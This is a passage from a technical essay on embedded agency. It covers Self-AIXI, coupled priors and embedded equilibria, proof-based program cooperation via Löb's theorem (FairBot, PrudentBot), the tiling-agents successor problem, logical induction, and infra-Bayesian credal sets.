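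This is only one step of planning, but the agent can come to plan further ahead. Suppose it can take a reward of 0.6 now or walk on to a second fork, where one path has a reward of 1 and the other has none. If its self-model predicts a coin flip at the second fork, the expected reward for walking on is 0.5, so it takes the 0.6. If the self-model has learned from experience elsewhere that the agent usually picks the better option, the expected reward for walking on is nearly 1, so it walks on. Once the self-model has learned that the agent plans one step ahead, the agent can plan two steps ahead, and so on.

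Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's under two main conditions. The first is that Self-AIXI has a grain of truth about itself, meaning that its own policy is among the policies it considers. Their paper left open how to satisfy this condition. Wyeth and colleagues have since done so with reflective oracles, as has *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. The second, the "sensibly off-policy" condition, requires roughly that the self-model not be much worse after actions the agent avoids than after those it expects to take. Catt and colleagues conjectured that all reasonable classes of hypotheses satisfy it.

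*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves that conjecture with a counterexample for Self-AIXI with a simplicity prior based on a suitable universal machine, and for every agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead. The construction builds on Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors. In the two-forks example, an agent whose self-model predicts that it will choose badly at the second fork never goes there, so it never discovers that it would have chosen well. Looking two steps ahead solves this case, but a longer corridor brings the problem back. If the planning horizon grows without limit, the convergence result no longer needs the condition.

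### Universes in place of environments

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about its own policy separate from its beliefs about its environment. Its actions change only the first, and its percepts change only the second. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans and colleagues, merges the two. Its agent's hypotheses are "universes", each of which gives probabilities for the whole history of the agent's actions and percepts. Joint AIXI also predicts such histories, but its own behaviour is not among its hypotheses.

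When an agent's beliefs about itself and its environment are "coupled", its own action can be evidence about what another agent will do. Suppose there are only two policies, "always cooperate" and "always defect". The agent thinks the other player is equally likely to be its exact copy or an independent draw, and each policy is equally likely in either case. The probability that both players cooperate is then 0.375, as is the probability that both defect, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 0.125. Before acting, the agent expects the other player to cooperate with probability 50%. Conditional on its own cooperation, the probability is 0.375/0.5, or 75%.

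The agent uses this 75% when it evaluates cooperation, which makes it an evidential decision theorist. With the same beliefs, it could instead follow causal decision theory by updating on percepts but not on its own actions, and it would then use 50% for either action. Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for the evidential rule. First, it allows forms of cooperation that causal reasoning excludes, though this will not persuade anyone who thinks such cooperation is a mistake. Second, it matches current AI models, which learn conditional probabilities and do not easily support causal interventions.

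An agent can condition on an action only if it gives that action positive probability, which was the problem with the two bills in the first section. Here the agent must satisfy a "grain of uncertainty", meaning its beliefs give positive probability to every finite history and every next action. Giving some weight to a single hypothesis in which everything happens at random is enough. This avoids dividing zero by zero, but it does not make the resulting beliefs sensible.

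An agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent with the corresponding beliefs about environments if its prior treats its own policy and its environment as independent and every universe gives every history positive probability. This result is an inclusion in the sense used in the first section.

### Functional similarity as joint compressibility

Meulemans and colleagues measure the link between a policy π and an environment ν by

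log [*w*(π, ν) / (*w*(π) · *w*(ν))],

where *w*(π, ν) is the prior weight of the universe that combines them, and *w*(π) and *w*(ν) are the total weights of all universes with that policy or that environment. They call this the degree of functional similarity. It is zero if the prior treats the two as independent. In the example above, it is log₂(0.375/0.25), or about 0.58 bits, for two cooperators, and −1 bit for a cooperator facing a defector.

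With a simplicity prior, a universe's weight is roughly 2^−*K*, where *K* is the length of its shortest description. The degree of similarity is then roughly *K*(π) + *K*(ν) − *K*(π, ν), up to a constant. This is the number of bits saved by describing the policy π and the environment ν together instead of separately. If two copies of a 1,000-bit agent play a simple game, the joint description includes the agent's program only once, which saves about 1,000 bits. If the agents share only a subroutine, the saving is about the length of that subroutine.

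This formula is informal, but Meulemans and colleagues prove that a simplicity prior is coupled whichever universal machine defines it, and that some pairs of policies and environments have an arbitrarily high degree of similarity. The basic idea of the proof is to build both the policy and the environment from the same complicated function.

The theorem establishes that highly similar pairs exist. This is weaker than their conclusion that reasoning about similar agents follows from Occam's razor, because the weight an agent gives to the hypothesis that a particular opponent is its copy still depends on the universal machine. Coupling also doesn't always affect prediction, since some strongly coupled priors make the same predictions as their decoupled counterparts. On average, a coupled prior predicts at least as well as the decoupled prior built from it, but this average is over universes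 weighted by the coupled prior itself.

### Embedded equilibria

A "subjective embedded equilibrium" among several such agents consists of a policy and a set of beliefs for each agent. Each policy must be a best response, by the evidential rule, to that agent's own beliefs. Those beliefs must give the right probabilities for the actual course of play, but they can be wrong about moves nobody makes.

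The main convergence theorem applies to infinitely repeated games where every player sees all moves and knows its own payoffs. It assumes that each agent's prior contains a grain of truth about the universe it lives in, that its beliefs satisfy the grain of uncertainty condition, and that it always plays an exact best response. Under these assumptions, for any ε > 0 there is a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the rest of the game is a subjective embedded equilibrium, except that the agents' beliefs may be off by up to ε.

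In the main example, two identical agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and care only about the current round, so neither cooperates out of fear of retaliation. Each gets a payoff of 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent gives a prior weight α to the hypothesis that the other is its copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw. With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once it considers the copy hypothesis more likely than not.

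Let *m* be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in every round so far. After a run of mutual defection, the probability of the copy hypothesis is α/(α + (1 − α)*m*), because independent agents require two draws of such a policy, whereas copies require only one. If α is 10%, the agents begin by defecting. By the time *m* has fallen to 10%, the probability that they are copies has reached about 53%, and they have switched to cooperating forever. But if *m* never falls below 20%, because the prior gives a lot of weight to policies that always defect, that probability never exceeds 36% and they defect forever. Both outcomes are subjective embedded equilibria, so the theorem does not predict cooperation, and which outcome occurs depends on the prior.

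If all agents have the same mixture of universes, their play also comes close to an "embedded equilibrium", in which a shared distribution, rather than each agent's private beliefs, determines what would happen if an agent deviated. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for some choice of this distribution. Mutual cooperation between twins in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is also an embedded equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium.

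The result weakens considerably outside these repeated games. When agents also have to learn their rewards and observe only part of what happens, they converge to a version of the equilibrium that allows for private, correlated information. But Meulemans and colleagues prove that in this setting every set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. For example, all the agents might do nothing forever because each believes that any action would be catastrophic. Converging to such an equilibrium therefore implies very little about how well the agents behave.

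An ordinary Bayesian agent can reach the same cooperation in the more general setting, with the same critical value of α. It needs a hypothesis that the environment copies its move. This agent falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other player's cooperation, while the embedded agent treats its own cooperation as evidence of the other player's. In this setting, the two kinds of agent have mathematically identical subjective equilibria, so translating between them changes nobody's play, but it loses the distinction between cause and evidence.

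This framework takes its simplicity prior, loss bound and convergence of predictions from AIXI and the theory of Bayesian prediction behind it. It uses reflective oracles as one of its two ways to obtain a grain of truth, and it chooses actions by evidential decision theory. Its convergence theorem adapts Kalai and Lehrer's, and its equilibria build on the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's "dependency equilibria", in which players' choices may depend on one another. Its main additions are the equilibrium concepts for coupled beliefs, the theorem about simplicity priors, and a second kind of oracle.

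### What self-reference costs

The new oracle, the "reflective universal inductor", answers questions about a single predictor, a mixture over machines that can consult the same oracle, so the predictor can predict agents that themselves rely on it. Unlike a reflective oracle, it does not assign arbitrary outputs to machines that never halt. But all agents must share one prior, and a machine can ask only a limited number of questions for each bit of output. This limit rules out exact planning over an infinite horizon, though agents that plan further and more accurately over time still converge to approximate equilibria.

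Agents that use a reflective oracle can have different priors, but they must all use the same oracle, and the choice of oracle can determine what they do. Suppose two machines are meant to show the same side of a coin. Each queries the oracle on whether the other shows heads with probability greater than 1/2, then copies the likelier side. An oracle can consistently make both show heads, both show tails, or both flip fair coins. The machines do not communicate, so any coordination comes from the shared oracle. The theorem that reflective oracles exist does not select among these oracles, and it does not cover two agents that use different ones. Uniqueness is also an open question for reflective universal inductors.

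All these agents still need unlimited computation, so they address only part of the embedding problem. They can be part of the world they model, but unlike a real agent, they are not smaller than it. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a more radical model, in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that a neural network trained on data from interacting agents is a practical counterpart of their predictor, since it can predict mutually predicting agents without simulating the whole regress. For now this is only an analogy, because a trained network has no guaranteed grain of truth, which the convergence theorems require.

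The evidential rule is a separate choice, and not all the results depend on it. The theorem that an agent's predictions converge holds for any policy, if the universe containing that policy is among the agent's hypotheses. A causal agent that meets this condition would learn to predict itself and its twin as well as an evidential agent does. It would then defect in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, correctly predicting that its twin will do the same.

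## Agents that reason with proofs, and beliefs about unproved mathematics

The agents in the previous section predict one another with the help of an oracle. A program that can read another program's source code can instead search for a mathematical proof of what the other program will do. Two programs that do this can cooperate in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma without being copies of each other. This result depends on Löb's theorem, which also prevents an agent that acts only on proofs from fully trusting a successor with the same axioms. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved yet.

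### FairBot

The simplest cooperative program that reads its opponent's code is CliqueBot, which cooperates if that code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting a different program. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair a "program equilibrium", meaning a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player chooses a program to submit. But CliqueBot defects against a copy of itself with one extra comment in the code. Running the opponent's code to see what it does doesn't easily solve this, because two programs that simulate each other never finish. Levine mentions a way to avoid the endless simulation, in which each program sometimes acts without simulating.

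*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied a program called FairBot, which cooperates if Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It can also describe programs and proofs, because numbers can encode both.

If PA proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent cooperates too. The outcome is less clear when FairBot plays another FairBot. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent.

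### Löb's theorem and the proof that two FairBots cooperate

The notation □φ stands for the arithmetical sentence "PA proves φ". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. The sentence □φ → φ expresses that PA's proofs of φ are reliable, and by Löb's theorem PA can prove this only for the sentences it already proves. If φ is a contradiction, □φ → φ amounts to "PA is consistent", so PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

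The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself: PA proves that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ. If PA also proves □φ → φ, then it proves each of these lines:

1. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), because ψ and □ψ → φ are equivalent.
2. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), because a proof of an implication and a proof of its first part combine into a proof of its second part.
3. □ψ → □□ψ, because checking a proof of ψ gives a proof that ψ is provable.
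4. □ψ → □φ, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □ψ → φ, from line 4 and the assumption □φ → φ.
6. ψ, because it is equivalent to line 5.
7. □ψ, because PA has just proved ψ.
8. φ, from lines 5 and 7.

Now let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". Barasz and colleagues show that PA proves the following:

1. □A → B and □B → A, directly from the two programs' code.
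2. (□A and □B) → (A and B), by combining the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both sentences contains a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it is searching for and cooperates. The two programs can have different code and even use different formal systems, as long as both systems can prove everything in some common system strong enough for the argument. They cooperate rather than defect because FairBot needs a proof in order to cooperate. A program that instead cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects will defect against itself.

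Two FairBots can run in separate rooms, so neither one's output affects the other's. From a causal point of view, one of them could apparently do better by defecting, because the other would still cooperate. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, replies that no program can defect while FairBot cooperates with it, and he takes this as a challenge to causal decision theory. A causal decision theorist can answer that choosing which program to submit does affect the opponent, because the opponent reads that program. The dispute is then again about whether to evaluate the act or the disposition behind it.

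FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, even though defecting would earn more. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. FairBot does defect against DefectBot, but PA cannot prove this. FairBot defects because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and an inconsistent PA would contain such a proof. PrudentBot therefore looks for the second proof in PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. This lets it cooperate with itself and with FairBot.

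### Proofs of limited length

FairBot may have to search forever, so Critch replaced it with FairBotₖ, which checks all proofs of up to *k* characters and defects if it finds none. For large enough *k*, two copies cooperate, even though each program seems to wait for the other until both reach their search limits and defect. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, himself included, got the answer wrong at first.

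Here □ₖφ means "φ has a proof of at most *k* characters", and *p*(*k*) is a statement that contains the number *k*, such as "two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate". Roughly, Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem is that if the proof system proves □ₖ*p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) for all *k*, then it proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. The argument follows the eight lines above, with a bound on the length of each proof. Line 3 adds the most length, because it requires a proof that another proof exists. But writing down the number *k* takes only about log *k* symbols, so the proofs in the argument can be very short compared with *k*.

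The published proof had a gap. According to Levine, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found it while checking a list of open problems and proposed a repair, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026. Levine calls the missing condition "internal domination", which presumably means that the proof system itself must be able to prove that the budget eventually exceeds the cost. The 2016 argument treats the fact that this inequality holds for large *k* as enough to show that the system proves it, but PA does not prove every true statement about computable functions.

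Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since proved a bounded Löb theorem for one specific system, PA with names for the two actions (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026). They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step, so FairBotₖ's cooperation with itself no longer depends on unproved assumptions about that system. Critch had expected the resources line 3 requires to grow in proportion to the length of the proof being checked. Duclaux and colleagues prove only that these resources are bounded by a polynomial of degree 16 in that length, which is enough for the theorem.

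It is enough only for very large budgets, though. A budget of 10^100 has 333 binary digits, and 333^16 is about 10^40, far below the budget. But a budget of 10^30 has 100 binary digits, and 100^16 is 10^32, which exceeds it. This calculation ignores constant factors, and the true threshold may be much lower, but nobody has computed it. Levine lists as open the general question of how many symbols the shortest proof of φ may need, given a proof of □φ → φ with *k* symbols.

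### What the machine-checked version settles

The formalization has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by language models. About 96,000 of those lines deal with the resources that line 3 requires. Lean checks the proofs, so readers don't have to trust the models, but they do have to check that the definitions match the intended concepts.

Duclaux and colleagues also settled an open problem about what happens when FairBotₖ plays its mirror image, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Swapping the two actions in both programs therefore turns each program into the other and reverses its action, so one program cooperates and the other defects. No opponent can exploit FairBotₖ, so it is the one that defects, whatever *k* is.

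The formalization settles 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs, counting each program against itself. The other nine depend on whether a program can prove, within its budget, that another program's search fails. Suppose an opponent cooperates only because it searched all proofs of up to *k* symbols and did not find the one it was looking for. To cooperate, FairBotₖ needs a proof of at most *k* symbols that this search fails. This is closely related to proving, in about *n* symbols, that the system contains no contradiction of at most *n* symbols. Each such statement can be proved by checking every case, but nobody knows whether it has a proof of only about *n* symbols.

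PrudentBot has the same problem. Barasz and colleagues expected their theorems to hold for bounded programs "with the right parameters". But if a bounded PrudentBot uses the same budget *k* for both checks, whether it cooperates with itself or with FairBotₖ is undecided. A larger budget for the second check might help, as PA+1 does in the unbounded version. FairBot's cooperation with itself carries over to bounded programs, though the threshold is unknown. PrudentBot's has not yet been shown to carry over when both checks share a budget.

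All of these results assume that each program sees the other's exact code, and Duclaux and colleagues prove that this assumption matters. If each player can always switch to a program that plays differently but looks the same to the opponent, the only outcomes of pure program equilibria are the pure Nash equilibria of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. They also simulated populations of eight programs that receive only a noisy signal of the opponent's identity, and assumed that searches fail in the undecided cases, where they might succeed. In one version, programs cooperate only if at least 80% confident of facing a program they would cooperate with. Every population reached full cooperation once the signal removed 48% of the uncertainty, and none did at 47%. Programs that demanded certainty cooperated only with full transparency.

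### Löb's theorem as an obstacle

The theorem can also lead a proof-based agent to a bad choice. Suppose an agent choosing between the $5 and $10 bills from the first section looks for a proof of the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If a proof exists, the agent takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of the statement is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that the statement is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem the statement is provable, and the agent takes the $5.

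Duclaux and colleagues found a similar effect in a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. Given a large enough budget, this program defects against everyone, contrary to an earlier claim that it cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates.

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a more general problem that arises when an agent wants to build a successor. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove in PA that the action is safe, and the successor would follow the same rule with the same axioms. From the successor's code, the agent can prove that if the successor takes action *b*, then PA proves that *b* is safe. The agent must still infer "*b* is safe" from "PA proves that *b* is safe". By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this step only if it already proves that *b* is safe. The agent would therefore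 have to check every action the successor might take, which defeats the purpose of building one.

One partial solution is to give the successor weaker axioms. An agent that uses PA+1 knows that PA is consistent. This is enough for it to trust a PA-based successor's proofs of safety if "safe" means that a certain checkable event never happens. If PA proved that an unsafe action was safe, it would also prove that the event happens, and so it would be inconsistent. But the successor cannot trust another successor that also uses PA. An agent that starts with PA+10 can have a line of ten successors, each with weaker axioms than the last. There are also infinite sequences of theories in which each proves the next one consistent, but even there no agent can give its successor its own axioms.

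Another option is to limit the length of the successor's proofs. For any fixed budget *k* and any action *b*, PA can prove that if a proof of at most *k* symbols shows *b* to be safe, then *b* is safe, because a finite search either finds such a proof or shows that there is none. The remaining obstacle is the amount of work this takes. For a clearly unsafe action, the statement is about as hard to prove as the absence of contradictions of up to roughly *k* symbols, so the work an agent must do to trust a bounded successor depends on the same kind of question as the undecided games.

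The announcement of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* describes the paper's solutions as partial and leaves open how to extend them to agents that reason with probabilities and to agents with limited resources.

### Prices for unproved sentences

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about mathematics, because a coherent probability function gives every theorem a probability of 1, however hard it is to prove. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Logical Induction* (2016). MIRI explains it with an analogy in which each mathematical sentence is a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. If the share costs 50 cents on day *n*, the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 50% on that day.

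The formal definition has three parts. A deductive process proves more and more theorems as the days pass, and eventually proves every theorem of some fixed set of axioms. A market is a sequence of prices, where Pₙ(φ) is the price of the sentence φ on day *n*. A trader is a rule that buys and sells shares each day, in amounts that depend continuously on the prices so far. A trader is efficient if it can compute its orders for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*.

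We value a trader's holdings each day under every assignment of truth values that the theorems proved so far do not rule out. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all of these assignments, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A computable market that no efficient trader exploits is a "logical inductor". *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the theorem that every deductive process has a logical inductor.

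Here is an example of a market that fails the test. A program performs a long calculation on its input *n* and then doubles the result. Let φₙ be the sentence "on input *n*, the output is even". Every φₙ is true because the program doubles its result, but the deductive process runs the program each time without using this fact, and proves φₙ only on day 2ⁿ. The market doesn't use it either, and sells φₙ for 50 cents on day *n*.

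A trader can limit its possible losses by buying one share at a time and waiting for the proof before buying the next. If it bought a share every day, its unproved shares would pile up, and so would its possible losses. It buys φ₁ on day 1 and collects $1 on day 2. It then buys φ₂ and collects on day 4, buys φ₄ and collects on day 16, and buys φ₁₆ and collects on day 65,536. By then it has made $2. It never risks more than 50 cents of its own money, and its profit grows without limit, so it exploits the market. At a price of 99 cents, its profit would grow more slowly but still without limit. To avoid exploitation, the price of φₙ on day *n* must approach $1 as *n* grows, long before the deductive process proves φₙ.

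### How to build a logical inductor

The simplest case is a market with one sentence and one trader. The price rises if the trader places an order to buy and falls if it places an order to sell. Because the orders depend continuously on the price, there is always a price at which this adjustment stops. Either the trader places no order at that price, or the price is $1, where no buyer can profit, or it is $0, where no seller can. For many sentences at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees suitable prices, much as Kakutani's theorem guarantees a reflective oracle. A program can find prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*, and so at most $1 in total.

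The market has to withstand infinitely many traders, so the construction combines them into one. It lists all the efficient traders, adds a new one each day, and scales down the orders of any that might lose more than a fixed budget. It also gives the traders weights that shrink fast enough to keep their total possible loss finite. If some trader could exploit the market, its profits would eventually exceed this loss, and the combined trader would exploit the market too. But the market's prices are set so that the combined trader never gains more than $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market. The procedure is computable, though far too slow to be practical.

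### What follows from the criterion

*Logical Induction* derives a long list of properties from this criterion. The most important are these:

- Convergence: for every sentence φ, the price Pₙ(φ) approaches a limit. The limits form a coherent probability distribution, which gives every theorem a probability of 1 and gives every sentence the axioms do not settle a probability strictly between 0 and 1.
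- Timely learning: if a program can write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, …, taking time polynomial in *n* for φₙ, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1. This holds however long the proofs are.
- Calibration: take a sequence of sentences that a program can write down equally fast, and suppose the deductive process eventually settles each one. Average the difference between price and truth value over the first *n* sentences. This average comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again, although it need not stay there. It does converge to zero if we count only sentences so far apart that the process settles each one before the next comes up.
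- Self-trust: choose a later day *f*(*n*) and a threshold *p*. Let *I* be a quantity that rises continuously from 0 to 1 as the later price of φₙ rises from *p* to slightly above *p*. Write Eₙ for expected values under the prices of day *n*, and count φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then Eₙ[φₙ · *I*] is at least *p* · Eₙ[*I*], up to an error that vanishes as *n* grows.

Suppose today's prices give a 50% chance that a sentence's price will later be above 90 cents. Self-trust then implies that the probability today of both this happening and the sentence being true is at least about 45%.

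The threshold has to be gradual because of sentences such as "the price of this sentence on day *n* is below 50 cents". Buyers profit if the price is clearly below 50 cents, because the sentence is then true, and sellers profit if it is above, because the sentence is then false. The price therefore approaches 50 cents, and predicting which side of 50 cents it will be on is as hard as predicting a fair coin flip.

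Domination carries over from Solomonoff's theory in a limited form. If the language includes symbols for an infinite sequence of bits that the axioms don't constrain, the limiting price of "the sequence begins with *x*" is at least *c* · *M*(*x*), where *M* is Solomonoff's prior and *c* is a positive constant. This guarantee applies to the limiting prices, which no program can compute. The prices on any given day have no comparable guarantee, so the bound on total prediction loss does not carry over.

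None of these results constrains the prices on any particular day. *Logical Induction* proves that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on finitely many days. We could set every price to 50 cents for the first billion days and still satisfy the criterion. The example with the even numbers shows the same weakness, since a trader that has found a perfect pattern has earned only $2 after 65,536 days.

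### Successors and choices

Logical inductors can trust their own future reasoning in a way that proof-based agents cannot. A proof-based agent would need PA to prove □φ → φ for sentences it has not yet proved, which Löb's theorem rules out. A logical inductor only needs its current prices to approximately match its expected future prices, and it may be wrong at any finite stage.

A logical inductor can also be confident of things it cannot prove in time. The sentences "the axioms lead to no contradiction within *n* symbols" are all theorems if the axioms are consistent, and they are easy to write down, so timely learning implies that their prices approach $1. Similarly, a program that cooperated whenever the price of "the opponent cooperates" was above 90 cents would not need the short proofs that FairBotₖ's search may fail to find. But it would lose FairBot's guarantee against exploitation,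 because the price might be wrong on any given day.

This only partly eases the successor problem. Self-trust applies to the later prices of the same market, whereas a successor may be a different program. Even two logical inductors with the same axioms can disagree forever about sentences that the axioms leave open. Self-trust also concerns the accuracy of later beliefs, whereas an agent that builds a successor needs to know whether the successor's actions will serve the agent's goals. A logical inductor has no goals or actions. Building a successor may also be a single irreversible decision, for which a guarantee about the limit is of little use.

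Conditional probabilities are unreliable for actions that the agent almost never takes. This is a problem for the obvious way to add actions, which is to give the agent a utility function and have it choose the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. Suppose the price of "the agent turns right" is 0.1 cents, and the price of "the agent turns right and does well" is either 0.09 or 0.01 cents. The conditional probability of doing well is 90% in the first case and 10% in the second, though the prices differ by less than a tenth of a cent. The criterion allows errors that vanish in the limit, so it no longer constrains the ratio of the two prices as both approach zero. A trader who is wrong about right turns loses almost nothing if the agent never turns right, and that trader may be the reason it never does. The cosmic ray in the first section and AIXI's dogmatic prior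 involve the same problem.

Occasional random actions would generate the missing evidence, but that evidence can mislead the agent when other agents respond to the reasons for an action. For example, an opponent in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma might read the agent's code and cooperate when it predicts that the agent will choose to cooperate, but be unable to predict the agent's random moves. In rounds where the agent moves randomly, the opponent's move does not depend on what the agent does, so defecting earns more. An agent that learns from those rounds will start to defect deliberately, and its opponent will then defect too.

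## Infra-Bayesianism: acting on sets of probability distributions

Logical inductors can make predictions about a world that is too complex for them to model, but they don't choose actions. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a theory of how agents can learn and make choices in such a world. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent judges each policy by the worst result that the hypothesis allows.

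### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

An agent smaller than its world cannot assume realizability, because it cannot specify a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, calls this limit "irreflexivity".

In Gelb's example of what can go wrong, an agent watches a sequence of coin flips and assumes that the coin has a fixed but unknown bias. After *h* heads in *n* flips, it gives heads a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. If the flips strictly alternate, this forecast approaches 1/2, the best that a fixed bias can do. But if the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, the forecast never settles. After seven flips the agent has seen five heads, so it gives heads a probability of 6/9, and the next eight flips are all tails. At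 the end of each later block, it gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that will not come up in the next block.

One reader objected that an agent can sometimes learn which hypothesis is true without being able to compute any of them. Suppose an unknown function takes a graph and returns either the size of its largest group of points that are all joined to one another or the size of its largest group with no two points joined. Both are very hard to compute for large graphs. But the learner can submit a graph of ten points that are all joined to one another, and the answer will be 10 in the first case and 1 in the second. The reply was that such cases are possible but contrived, and that nobody could write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. That claim about the universe seems right.

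*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Vanessa, gives "every other bit is a 0" as an example of a partial hypothesis. The hypothesis is the set of all distributions over bit sequences in which every other bit is a 0, and it can be true even if no computer could generate the remaining bits. An agent that earns 1 for each bit it guesses correctly can use this hypothesis to guarantee itself at least half of the maximum reward.

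Infra-Bayesianism still assumes realizability, but in a much weaker form, because the agent's class only has to contain a true partial description of the world. The set of all distributions is always a true description, but it supports almost no guarantees. The agent's guarantees are therefore only as strong as the most informative true hypothesis in its class allows.

### Credal sets and the worst-case rule

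A credal set is a nonempty set of probability distributions that is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members, and closed, meaning it contains its limit points. The members have no weights. Economists call this kind of uncertainty "Knightian", after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risks with known probabilities. The lower expectation of a quantity is its smallest expected value among the members of the credal set. The worst-case rule is to choose the policy with the highest lower expectation of utility.

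Suppose an agent knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.7. A bet that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.4 to the agent, because it values each bet by its worst case, and the lowest probability of heads in that range is 0.4. A bet that pays 1 on tails is worth 0.3. The agent therefore prefers the bet on heads to a sure 0.35, and a sure 0.35 to the bet on tails. The two bets together always pay 1, although their separate values add up to 0.7.

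This behaviour violates the independence axiom from the first section. The agent prefers the bet on heads to the bet on tails, but mixing each bet half and half with the bet on heads reverses that preference. The first mixture is just the bet on heads, still worth 0.4. The second pays 1 with probability 0.5 whatever the coin's bias, so it is worth 0.5. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that weaker axioms lead to the worst-case rule.

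In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) motivates credal sets with a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg made famous. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whether they are betting on red or black. No single prior explains this, because it would have to give both red and black a probability below one half in the second urn. A credal set in which the probability of red runs from 0.3 to 0.7 explains the preference if bets are judged by their worst case, since either bet on the second urn then has a 0.3 probability of winning, compared with 0.5 for the first.

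Gelb also describes a bet in which a Bayesian loses money. There are two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of either answer. Omega, an accurate predictor, picks one of them, and the agent can bet on yes, bet on no or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that Omega's choice is unrelated to the answers, accepts. But Omega picks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one, and Bob is right about both only a quarter of the time. His expected result is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1, a loss of 47.5 cents per round. An infra-Bayesian agent whose credal set allows for any choice by Omega declines to bet.

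A Bayesian who gave enough weight to the hypothesis that Omega picks questions this way would also decline, though Gelb considers this an odd causal structure to believe in. The example therefore counts against Bob's prior, not against every prior. The advantage of the credal set is that the agent doesn't need to have anticipated Omega's strategy.

### Updating without contradicting earlier plans

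An agent has to revise its credal set when it observes something. Applying Bayes's rule to each distribution in the set separately, which is the obvious method, can make the agent abandon the plan it judged best before the observation.

Diffractor and Vanessa show this with two environments. In both, a fair coin lands, the agent sees it and then announces "heads" or "tails". In COPY, the agent gets 1 if its announcement matches the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it announces. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for announcing "tails" and 0 for announcing "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in. When the coin lands tails, it should clearly announce "tails", which helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. With that part of the plan fixed, these are the expected rewards before the flip:

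| Announcement if the coin lands heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

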